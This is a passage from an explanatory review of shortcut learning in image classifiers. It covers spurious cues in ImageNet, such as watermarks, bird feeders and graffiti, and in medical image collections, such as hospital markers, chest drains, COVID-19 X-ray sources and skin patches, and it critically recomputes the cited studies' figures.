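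Janouskova and colleagues propose classifying both the whole picture and the crop, then keeping the more confident answer after weighting confidence by how clearly the detector picked out an object. This was more accurate than using the whole picture alone on fungi (48.17%) and on ordinary ImageNet pictures (83.38%). On the computer-generated dogs it reached 82.95%, well below the result with crops alone, so the method doesn't always identify misleading backgrounds.

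Using the background is a fault only when the link between background and label fails where people use the model. For example, a camera-trap classifier that has learned the scenery at ten cameras may work well while those cameras stay in place, but badly if an ecologist installs new ones. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that research has concentrated on new locations and neglected what ecologists often need, a model that keeps working at the same cameras over time. Even at the same cameras, the link may weaken as plants grow and animals move with the seasons.

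The study by Xiao and colleagues allows a rough calculation of when the background stops being worth using. They trained another network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background carried no information about the class. Its accuracy hardly depended on the background:

| Test pictures | Ordinary network | Network trained on random backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 85.95 | 73.23 |
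| Object on a background from the same class | 73.80 | 71.33 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.58 | 71.53 |

The ordinary network is 12.7 points better on unaltered pictures and 18.0 points worse on random backgrounds. Suppose that, where people use the model, a share q of the pictures resemble those with random backgrounds and the rest resemble the unaltered ones. The two networks are then equally accurate when

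85.95 − 32.37q = 73.23 − 1.70q

which gives q ≈ 0.41. If fewer than about 41% of the pictures have unrelated backgrounds, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes, and above that share the other network does.

This threshold is partly a result of the cutting and pasting, since the second network never saw an unaltered picture in training. If the pictures with fitting backgrounds are pasted too, as in the second row, the ordinary network's advantage shrinks to 2.5 points and the threshold falls to about 12%. By either calculation, the ordinary network is the better choice if nearly all pictures will have the usual backgrounds, and the second network is better if half of them will have unrelated backgrounds.

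## Which shortcuts have been found in ImageNet?

ImageNet is a collection of web photographs sorted by the object they show. The version researchers use most has 1,000 classes, each with up to about 1,300 training pictures and 50 validation pictures for testing.

ImageNet has more than a million pictures, too many to check by eye for features that happen to accompany a label. Researchers have found most of its spurious correlations by noticing something odd in a trained network and then checking the training pictures.

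### Chinese characters on cartons

The best-known cue in ImageNet is a watermark in Chinese characters on pictures of cartons. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They computed heatmaps for a VGG16 network and sorted them into groups with an extended version of SpRAy. To choose which of the 1,000 classes to inspect first, they scored each class by how clearly its heatmaps fell into separate groups, comparing the distance between the groups with the spread inside them. They then inspected classes with high scores.

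To test the score, they searched 103 classes by hand for suspicious cues. Among the 20 classes with the highest scores, the ranking was a good guide to which contained such a cue. Among 63 random classes and the 20 with the lowest scores, it was little better than guessing, so a class with a low score may still contain one.

In the "carton" class, one group of pictures had Chinese characters across the middle and a second watermark, in Latin letters, at the bottom right. The Latin watermark, from the online marketplace Alibaba, also appears in many other classes. Anders and colleagues copied the watermarks from affected pictures and pasted them onto every validation picture from 100 classes. They then compared two versions of the network, each trained for ten extra rounds. One was trained on the original pictures and the other on pictures in which the watermark appeared in all classes, so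 that it no longer indicated a carton.

The two versions were about equally accurate on clean pictures, but the version with ordinary training did significantly worse on pictures with the Chinese characters. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from what the network had learned about the watermark, although the other version's practice with partly covered objects may also have helped it. The Alibaba watermark made little difference to either version.

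The same test showed little reliance on another suspected shortcut, a watermark in the bottom left corner that the heatmaps for "garbage truck" strongly highlighted. Pasting it onto other pictures barely affected accuracy. A third cue, the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles, caused accuracy to collapse, but it is a poor example of a shortcut because that pattern is what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle.

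### Do other classes respond to the characters?

Zhiheng Li and colleagues (2022) tested the shortcut's overall effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by adding a transparent Chinese watermark to the ImageNet validation pictures. This lowered performance by 10.6% on average, according to *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023). The figure includes any confusion caused by the added marks themselves, so it doesn't measure the shortcut alone.

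Bykov and colleagues wanted to know which classes respond to the watermark. They took 998 ImageNet pictures and made four altered copies of each, with a random string of seven symbols in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script or in numerals. The strings had the same font size and appeared at random positions. The researchers ran 20 well-known networks on all the pictures and recorded the output for each of the 1,000 classes. Let f_k be the output for class k, let x and x′ be random pictures, and let x + w be the picture x with a watermark. The measure was

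A_k = P(f_k(x + w) > f_k(x′))

A_k is again the area under the ROC curve, so 0.5 means the watermark has no effect on the output. Outputs already vary a lot between pictures, so the watermark must raise an output considerably for A_k to be close to 1.

Classes that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", responded most to Latin letters, Hindi script and numerals. The classes most responsive to Chinese characters included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and the values were clearly higher. The difference probably isn't explained only by Chinese characters having more strokes and perhaps standing out more, since one would then expect "web site" and "book jacket" to respond most to them too. The correlation between watermark and label is less certain for brooms and safes than for cartons, because Bykov and colleagues don't count the watermarked training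 pictures in each class.

Nearly all the networks had sensitive outputs, and the number reached 285 of 1,000 in GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet may use the watermark as a shortcut to fewer than 285 classes, because the count uses the larger of A_k and 1 − A_k, which is also high when the watermark lowers an output. A mark that hides part of an object could lower an output even in a network without any shortcut. A higher output for "broom" also doesn't change the network's answer unless it exceeds the output for the correct class.

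Sensitivity to watermarks also appears before the final outputs. DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each had units just before the output layer that separated watermarked from plain pictures with a score above 0.95. Developers often keep these layers and train only a new output layer, so a classifier for a quite different task can inherit the sensitivity.

### The stock-photo apple

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found another watermark on pictures of Granny Smith apples. Their method changes a picture slightly so that the network becomes as confident as possible in a chosen label. For a picture x₀ and a label k, it looks for

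x̂ = argmax log p(k | x), subject to (Σ_i |x_i − x₀_i|^1.5)^(1/1.5) ≤ ε

Here p(k | x) is the network's probability for the label, i runs over the pixel values, and ε limits the total change. The exponent is 1.5 because an exponent of 1 changes a few pixels to garish colours, while 2 spreads the changes over the whole background. The method also needs an adversarially robust network, which is trained on deliberately disturbed pictures, because changes too small to see can switch an ordinary network's label.

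When researchers altered other pictures so that a network would classify them as "Granny Smith", text-like shapes kept appearing. They found watermarks on 90 of the roughly 1,300 training pictures in the class, 53 of them from the photo agency iStockphoto. They then added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to their test pictures. In one example, this changed the network's answer for a bell pepper to "Granny Smith", with a probability of 0.65.

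The next table shows the effect on three networks. The paper doesn't give the number of false alarms, but the published percentages fit a test with 30 pictures of Granny Smith apples, so the number can be calculated.

| Network | Accuracy on all classes (%), without → with watermark | "Granny Smith" answers that were correct (%) | False "Granny Smith" answers (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
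| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5 → 50.4 | 61.1 → 43.8 | 14 → 27 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0 → 62.3 | 90.3 → 53.2 | 3 → 22 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with extra training pictures | 86.6 → 84.1 | 90.3 → 68.3 | 3 → 13 |

The shortcut is real but weak. Adding the watermark to a picture without apples makes the apple label more likely, but the test probably had about 30,000 pictures, so the ordinary ResNet-50 mistook only about 19 more of them for apples. Its overall accuracy fell by 13.7 points, which means it mislabeled thousands more pictures. Boreiko and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the lines in the watermark, which resemble features of bows, safety pins and reels. A large drop in accuracy after adding a watermark therefore does not prove that a network learned to link the watermark with a label.

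EfficientNet-B7 had trained on ImageNet, which is enough to explain the result. It had also trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million pictures. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that this collection contains the watermarked apples too, which is possible.

### Cages, hands and mannequins

Other cues are things that often appear in pictures with the object. When Boreiko and colleagues turned a picture of a coral reef into a "tiger shark", a shark appeared from the left, but when they turned it into a "white shark", a grid appeared instead. Many of the training pictures for "white shark" show parts of the cage that protects the photographer. The grids did not appear for tiger sharks or hammerheads.

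With "tench", a freshwater fish popular with anglers, the method sometimes drew fingers and faces. A large share of the training pictures show an angler holding up the catch. The shark and tench shortcuts are both plausible, and the method has an advantage over heatmaps because it can add a cage to a picture that has neither a cage nor a shark. But the researchers don't count the cages or hands or test photographs of empty cages or empty-handed anglers, and their altered pictures come from one robust network. By the standard used for the horse tag, both shortcuts are probable rather than well documented.

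Anders and colleagues report several such cues for VGG16, including mannequin heads for "stole", men's bare upper bodies for "swimming trunks", and a grey border and watermark for "mountain bike". A large group of "laptop" pictures showed the same computer-generated lid from the same angle, with different patterns printed on it. A mannequin head is harder to paste into a picture than a watermark, so the researchers altered the network's internal values instead. They trained a linear classifier to separate the internal values of pictures with the cue from those of pictures without it. This gave them a direction for the cue, and they moved the internal values of other pictures along it.

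One such shift, along the direction for mannequin heads, lowered the average output for the correct label from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the output for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53 (on a scale where 1 is the largest output for a picture). The direction clearly affects the output for "stole", but it is less clear that it represents only mannequin heads, because the pictures that define it show the heads with stoles. The researchers checked this with heatmaps, which highlighted the stole as well as the head in one of the layers they tested.

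Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, split VGG16's heatmaps for "basketball" into four parts. One part was mostly on the ball, and the others were on the court, the players' outfits and their faces. This is consistent with a shortcut, but the heatmaps don't show that a court without a ball would get the label.

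### Searching all 1,000 classes

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched every ImageNet class for cues that alone are enough to produce the label. They used a robust ResNet-50, for much the same reason as Boreiko and colleagues.

The last layer of such a network computes the output for each class as a weighted sum of 2,048 internal values. Let φ(x) be the list of internal values for picture x, and let w_k be the weights for class k. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives ψ_k(x), whose entries add up to the output, apart from a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues computed this list for all training pictures of a class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions v₁, v₂, … in which the lists vary most. The contribution of direction l to the output is

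α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) · ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

where ψ̄_k is the average list for the class and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The output is then the sum of these contributions and a constant c_k:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + c_k

A direction often corresponds to a group of similar pictures within the class. For "hummingbird", one direction corresponded to pictures with a bird feeder. The researchers found a feeder in 15% of the training pictures and part of one in another 15%.

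To see what a direction represents, the researchers started with a plain grey picture and altered it to increase α_l, while limiting the total change. For the feeder direction, the resulting picture showed a feeder and no bird. Their program did this for the 128 directions with the most variation in each class and kept the ten whose pictures made the network most confident in the class.

A researcher then looked at each of these directions, together with the five training pictures where it contributed most and their heatmaps. The researcher marked a direction as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, the training pictures consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them and removed doubtful ones, leaving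 322 cues in 233 classes. These are some of them:

| Class | Cue |
| --- | --- |
| Hummingbird | Bird feeders, red flowers |
| Freight car | Graffiti |
| Koala | Eucalyptus and other plants |
| Fireboat | Jets of water |
| Flagpole | Flags, mostly American |
| Gondola | Houses along a canal |
| Mountain bike | Forest |
| Quill | Handwriting |
| Puck | Ice hockey players and the edge of the rink |

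"Mountain bike" is on this list because of the forest, but Anders and colleagues noticed a grey border and watermark in the same class. One class can have several cues, and a search may find only some of them.

### Real pictures without the object

The researchers next looked for photographs that showed a cue without the object. They sorted nine million pictures from another collection, OpenImages, by α_l. From the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class, they kept those that lacked the object and that three ordinary networks also got wrong. Among the classes they illustrate, "hummingbird" had the fewest pictures left, with 77, and "freight car" had the most, with 179. OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so many of the hummingbird pictures showed red flowers, and the researchers added feeder pictures from Flickr.

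All four networks classified many real photographs of graffiti-covered walls as freight cars. Because the photographs were real, an editing artefact can't explain the mistakes. A peculiarity of the robust network can't either, since the ordinary networks made the same ones. The evidence is especially good for hummingbirds, because feeders appear in no other class of the training set, the researchers counted them, and real pictures of feeders without birds are also labelled as hummingbirds.

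An error is better evidence of a shortcut when the correct label is among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. "Bird feeder" and "graffiti" are not, and a person who had to pick a label from the list for an empty hummingbird feeder might also choose "hummingbird". But the networks also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird" and a grasshopper among leaves "koala", although "bee" and "grasshopper" are both classes. They labelled many fountains "fireboat" because jets of water are more common in the training pictures of fireboats than in those of fountains.

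To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, which covers 100 classes, each with one cue and 75 real pictures. Two people had to agree that a picture contained the cue but not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to give it the wrong label. A network's score for a class is the probability that it assigns the class a higher probability for a random validation picture of the object than for a random picture of the cue alone. The average score over the 100 classes should be close to 1 for a network that ignores the cues.

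The robust ResNet-50 scored only 0.630, compared with 0.851 for an ordinary ResNet-50. On flagpoles, the robust network scored 0.279, which means it usually rated a flag without a pole as more like a flagpole than a real flagpole. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to score higher. The larger ResNet-101 was an exception, scoring only 0.748 despite being more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 (82.8% compared with 81.2%). VOLO-D5 had the highest score of the networks trained only on the 1,000 classes, at 0.882.

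These scores don't measure how often a network fails on pictures of feeders or flags in general, because the researchers selected pictures that had already fooled other networks. In a small check without this selection, they collected ten pictures each of feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags. The robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the buildings "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". These rates are still high, but the robust network was the weakest in the comparison, and the researchers report no such check for the ordinary networks.

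### Does a larger ImageNet help?

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of the dataset with about 21,000 classes, including "flag", "bird feeder" and "eucalyptus". A network trained on it has to tell a feeder from a hummingbird, so the feeder should become a worse cue for the bird. Neuhaus and colleagues compared networks with the same design but different training. Some learned only the usual 1,000 classes, some learned ImageNet-21k first and then the 1,000 classes, and some learned only ImageNet-21k:

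| Network | 1,000 classes only | ImageNet-21k, then 1,000 classes | ImageNet-21k only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B (AugReg) | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.892 | 0.919 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the score for nine of the ten architectures tested both with and without it in the paper. The exception was DeiT3-S, whose score fell from 0.851 to 0.845.

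Part of the advantage in the last column probably comes from the longer list of labels, since a network that can answer "flag" is less likely to answer "flagpole". This can't explain the middle column, where the networks were limited to the same 1,000 labels and still kept most of the gain. The improvement for the two ConvNeXt networks may be exaggerated, because each picture was selected for fooling four networks, including a ConvNeXt-B. But none of the four was a vision transformer, and ViT-B still improved by almost 0.07.

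Neuhaus and colleagues write that the second stage of training, on the 1,000 classes, generally loses some of the benefit. They include the Swin networks in this pattern, but their results for these networks show the opposite. Swin-B's score rose from 0.808 with ImageNet-21k alone to 0.877 after the second stage.

A high average score can hide failures on individual classes. After both stages of training, some networks still scored around 0.5 on classes such as "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" or "pole", so they could hardly distinguish the cue from the object. Even a good score for a class doesn't guarantee correct answers, because it only compares the probabilities a network assigns to pictures with and without the object. The ConvNeXt-L trained with both stages labelled about three quarters of the pictures of handwriting "quill" (the paper gives both 71% and 76%), yet it scored 0.93 on that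 class because it was a little more confident when there was a quill.

The worst case in the paper is "puck", where a network with a score of 0.69 gave the label to all 75 pictures without a puck. In the training pictures, the puck is tiny or not visible, and the players and the rink fill the frame. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like. The usual test can't reveal this because its "puck" pictures also show hockey games.

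The networks in this comparison date from 2023 or earlier. Some were pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, often with captions, and scored about as well as those pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

### Where two searches disagree

Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi (2022) had already searched ImageNet for spurious cues and published the results as Salient ImageNet. They reported 630 cues in 357 classes, almost twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues reported. The two searches used different robust networks and different criteria for what to count.

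According to Neuhaus and colleagues, Singla and Feizi examined the five internal units that contributed most to each class on average. Five people looked at where each unit responded in the training images, and a unit counted as spurious if most of them judged that region to be outside the object. This criterion includes cues that merely support an answer. Neuhaus and colleagues wanted only cues that can produce the label without the object, so we would expect their list to be shorter.

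Conversely, Salient ImageNet lists no spurious cue for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "freight car", "koala", "tench" and "quill". Both searches found jets of water as a spurious cue for "fireboat". For the other classes that appear in both, the cues may or may not be the same.

Neuhaus and colleagues also found the bird feeder when they ran their own search on Singla and Feizi's network, and the graffiti and the koala's plants misled that network too, so the choice of network doesn't explain the missing cues. A more likely reason is that several of the five units often respond to the same pictures. For "badger", three of them had exactly the same five top pictures. Principal component analysis avoids much of this repetition because its directions are at right angles to each other, so it has a better chance of finding a smaller group, such as the pictures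 with feeders.

Repetition also exposed some inconsistent labelling. For "groom", four units responded to very similar pictures, but by majority vote three were labelled spurious and one a genuine feature. Neuhaus and colleagues found separate directions for the bride, for ceilings and lamps, and for trees and bushes.

Neuhaus and colleagues are describing a competing method here, and their comparison concentrates on classes where their own search had succeeded. Salient ImageNet lists cues in at least 124 classes where they report none, and some of those cues may matter even if they can't produce the label alone. Neither list is complete, but together they contain cues for at least 403 of the 1,000 classes.

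## Which shortcuts have been found in medical image collections?

Medical images show signs of disease, but also traces of the patient's care, such as a hospital's markers, a tube from treatment or a surgeon's ink. These traces often differ between sick and healthy patients, so a model can use them to predict a diagnosis. The best-studied cases involve chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and brain scans.

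### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH)'s public ChestX-ray14 collection, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

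The table gives each network's area under the ROC curve (AUC). If we pair each X-ray that shows pneumonia with each one that doesn't, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the network gives the pneumonia X-ray the higher score.

| Training X-rays | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
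| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on X-rays from one hospital did significantly worse on X-rays from the other. Neither network did significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance.

The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the combined test set, much more than on either hospital alone, because the hospitals had different pneumonia rates. If we randomly pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the combined collection, there is a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. The published scores imply that the network ranked nearly all of these pairs correctly, but only about four in five pairs within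 Mount Sinai. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

The network's score therefore fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana mostly because it lost an advantage that never depended on the disease, not because it had become worse at recognising pneumonia. Its Indiana score was still higher than those of the networks trained at a single hospital, though with 39 cases this may be due to chance.

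To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia rate at NIH (%) | AUC on the same mix | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
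| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals, the better the networks did on patients from the same mix, whichever hospital had the higher rate. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. It is less certain that the shortcut made them worse elsewhere. Their Indiana scores fell as the difference in rates grew, but the margins of error overlap.

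### The metal marker

Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to distinguish left from right.

Zech and colleagues showed that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue, but did not establish how the networks recognised it. The heatmaps came from the network that named the hospital, and the study reports no test in which the marker was removed. Later accounts sometimes treat the marker as the cue that the pneumonia networks used. For example, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, cite the study for the finding that models can detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays.

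They also argue that a network doesn't need the marker to do this. They divided the last layer's representation of each X-ray into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of these were enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The argument isn't conclusive, because a region's values in such a late layer also depend on pixels well outside it, so some of the 36 regions may still have responded to the marker.

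Similar cues exist within a single hospital. In a test on 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, a network identified without error whether each came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

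### Collapsed lungs that already have a drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. An X-ray taken after the drain is inserted still counts as positive in ChestX-ray14, whose makers extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. A model can therefore score well by detecting the drain, although the model would be most useful for patients who don't have one yet.

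In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network that Zech had trained on this collection. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, then checked every positive X-ray in the test set and found a drain in 80%.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
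| --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

These figures are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers compared each group with the same negative X-rays, the overall score should be the weighted average of the two groups' scores, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the gap between the two groups is large enough that the conclusion probably holds.

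Patients with drains may also have had collapses that are easier to see, and the researchers did not edit the drains out to check. They did find the same pattern when they grouped the positive X-rays by the network's internal values, without using the drain labels. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) supports the finding. It examined why models recognise collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. Drains are not equally common in men and women, so a model that relies on them could produce such a gap. In CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays, the gap was statistically significant with the usual mix of drains, but not after the researchers balanced the data by whether a drain was present. They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap. The loss of significance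 doesn't prove that the gap disappeared, but the result makes it much harder to attribute the original finding to a peculiarity of ChestX-ray14.

The flawed labels still affect research. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that process both images and text. ChestX-ray14 counts treated patients as positive, so the study repeats its main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist outlined every collapsed lung by hand.

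### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources also separated positive images from negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, of the University of Washington's Allen School, built networks in the same way to find out what such networks learned. Their study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, 2021).

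Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with the negative X-rays of ChestX-ray14. The second, from the Valencia region of Spain, had 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital. The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the dataset they were trained on. When networks trained on the first dataset were tested on the second, their performance fell by half (presumably measured as the margin above the 0.5 that guessing would score). Networks trained on the Spanish data also did poorly on the first dataset, so collecting all images in one region had not solved the problem.

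DeGrave and colleagues tested several other possible causes of the fall in accuracy. Simpler models lost as much accuracy as the original one. The positive X-rays from scientific papers might also show unusually clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with normal-looking lungs. They therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap in accuracy remained.

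They then looked for the cues in three ways. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The paper overstates its attribution method by describing it as guaranteed to give importance only to pixels that matter. The method extends Integrated Gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers.

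The second way was to train a pair of image generators. One generator, G, turned a negative X-ray into one that looked positive, and the other, F, did the reverse. A change there and back had to return roughly the original image x:

F(G(x)) ≈ x

This requirement discourages changes unrelated to the difference between the two groups. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The altered images reliably changed the classifiers' answers, but the generators changed several things at once, so this doesn't show how much each cue contributed.

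Third, in an intervention test, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the network's predicted probability of the disease. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In another test, they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive X-rays.

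| Change | Change in log odds | Change in odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive X-ray gets the marker of the negative one | −5.63 | divided by about 280 |
| Negative X-ray gets the marker of the positive one | +13.85 | multiplied by about a million |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 710 |

According to the paper's p-values, none of the 1,000 random patches lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more than the marker did. This control is better than the one in the horse study because it rules out the possibility that any edit of that size would have had the same effect. But these numbers come from single images, so they don't measure how often a marker changes a diagnosis.

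DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance was lost on outside data, and they reason that part of the rest probably came from shortcuts that work in both datasets. For example, the patients' position differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in both. The conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how much of the performance came from these shared shortcuts. Because datasets can share shortcuts, a model can pass a test at a new hospital and still rely on one.

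Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes the study as an audit of hundreds of models. The researchers rebuilt these models themselves, because other groups had published instructions for building their models but not the models. The study is therefore evidence about a common way of building such models, and any particular group's original model might have behaved differently.

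Another group later searched for shortcuts in the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, a popular collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections made by medical professionals. These three may still contain other shortcuts, because each network detects only the property it was trained to detect.

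Models for CT scans failed similarly. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a study by Silva and colleagues in which a model's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset. The drop shows that the model generalized poorly, but not which cue was responsible. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts were a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no imaging models fit for clinical use.

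### Patches and ink on skin

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes photographs of skin lesions for training models to recognise cancer. In a widely used version of the collection, about half of the benign lesions have a colourful patch, similar to a sticking plaster, next to them, but none of the malignant ones do. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) took 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant lesions from this collection, set some aside for testing and trained a VGG16 network on the rest. Heatmaps of the network's predictions highlighted the patches.

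The correlation could hardly be clearer, but the researchers' results suggest that it did little damage in their tests. They trained a second network without any of the pictures with patches, so it had no chance to learn the shortcut:

| Training pictures | AUC, test pictures without patches | AUC, all test pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Only those without patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |

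Both networks did better when the test included patches, and the second, which had never seen a patch, improved by almost as much as the first. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that the first network learned a shortcut. If half of the benign test pictures had patches, the second network must have ranked malignant lesions above benign ones with patches about 98% of the time, compared with 99% for the first network. The benign lesions with patches may be easy to recognise, or a patch may make a picture look unlike a malignant lesion even to a network that wasn't trained on patches.

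The comparison isn't entirely fair to the second network, which had far fewer benign pictures to learn from. It also can't show whether a network that has learned "patch means benign" makes the most dangerous mistake, missing a cancer with a patch next to it, because the test set contains no such picture. Adding patches to pictures of malignant lesions would test this.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) tested networks on these pictures and scored benign lesions with patches, benign lesions without patches, and cancers separately. It reports that standard networks relied on the patch, which made them less accurate on benign lesions without one. A training method from Rieger and colleagues that penalises the use of patches did worse in this study than in their own test, possibly because the 2023 study used a different network and a different measure. The correlation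 in the data is beyond doubt, but how much it harms a model seems to depend on the network and on how the harm is measured.

Surgical ink has the opposite effect, making harmless moles look malignant to a network. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network approved in Europe as a medical device, using three sets of pictures with 130 lesions each. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), violet skin markings raised the network's melanoma scores and led to significantly more false alarms.

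This case matters more for practice than the patches, because the network was already an approved product and the ink is routine in surgical care. The cause is less clear. Doctors mark suspicious lesions before removing them, so ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training pictures. The network might also have mistaken the ink for dark pigment, which would be an error but not a shortcut. Someone would have to count the markings in the training pictures to tell these explanations apart.

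### Brain scans without the skull

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, report a Clever Hans effect in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a widely used collection of brain scans. They suspected skull-stripping, a common preparation step in which software removes everything outside the brain. This leaves a sharp artificial edge, which a network might learn from instead of changes in the brain tissue.

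The researchers selected 990 MRI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They trained the same small network on scans with and without the skull. They also made black-and-white versions, in which every point brighter than a threshold became white and everything else black. This removed the contrast between grey and white matter and left only shapes. The table gives the average accuracy over up to 30 training runs, with the threshold as a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter:

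| Version of the scan | Whole head | Skull removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary greyscale | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0 | 81.6 |

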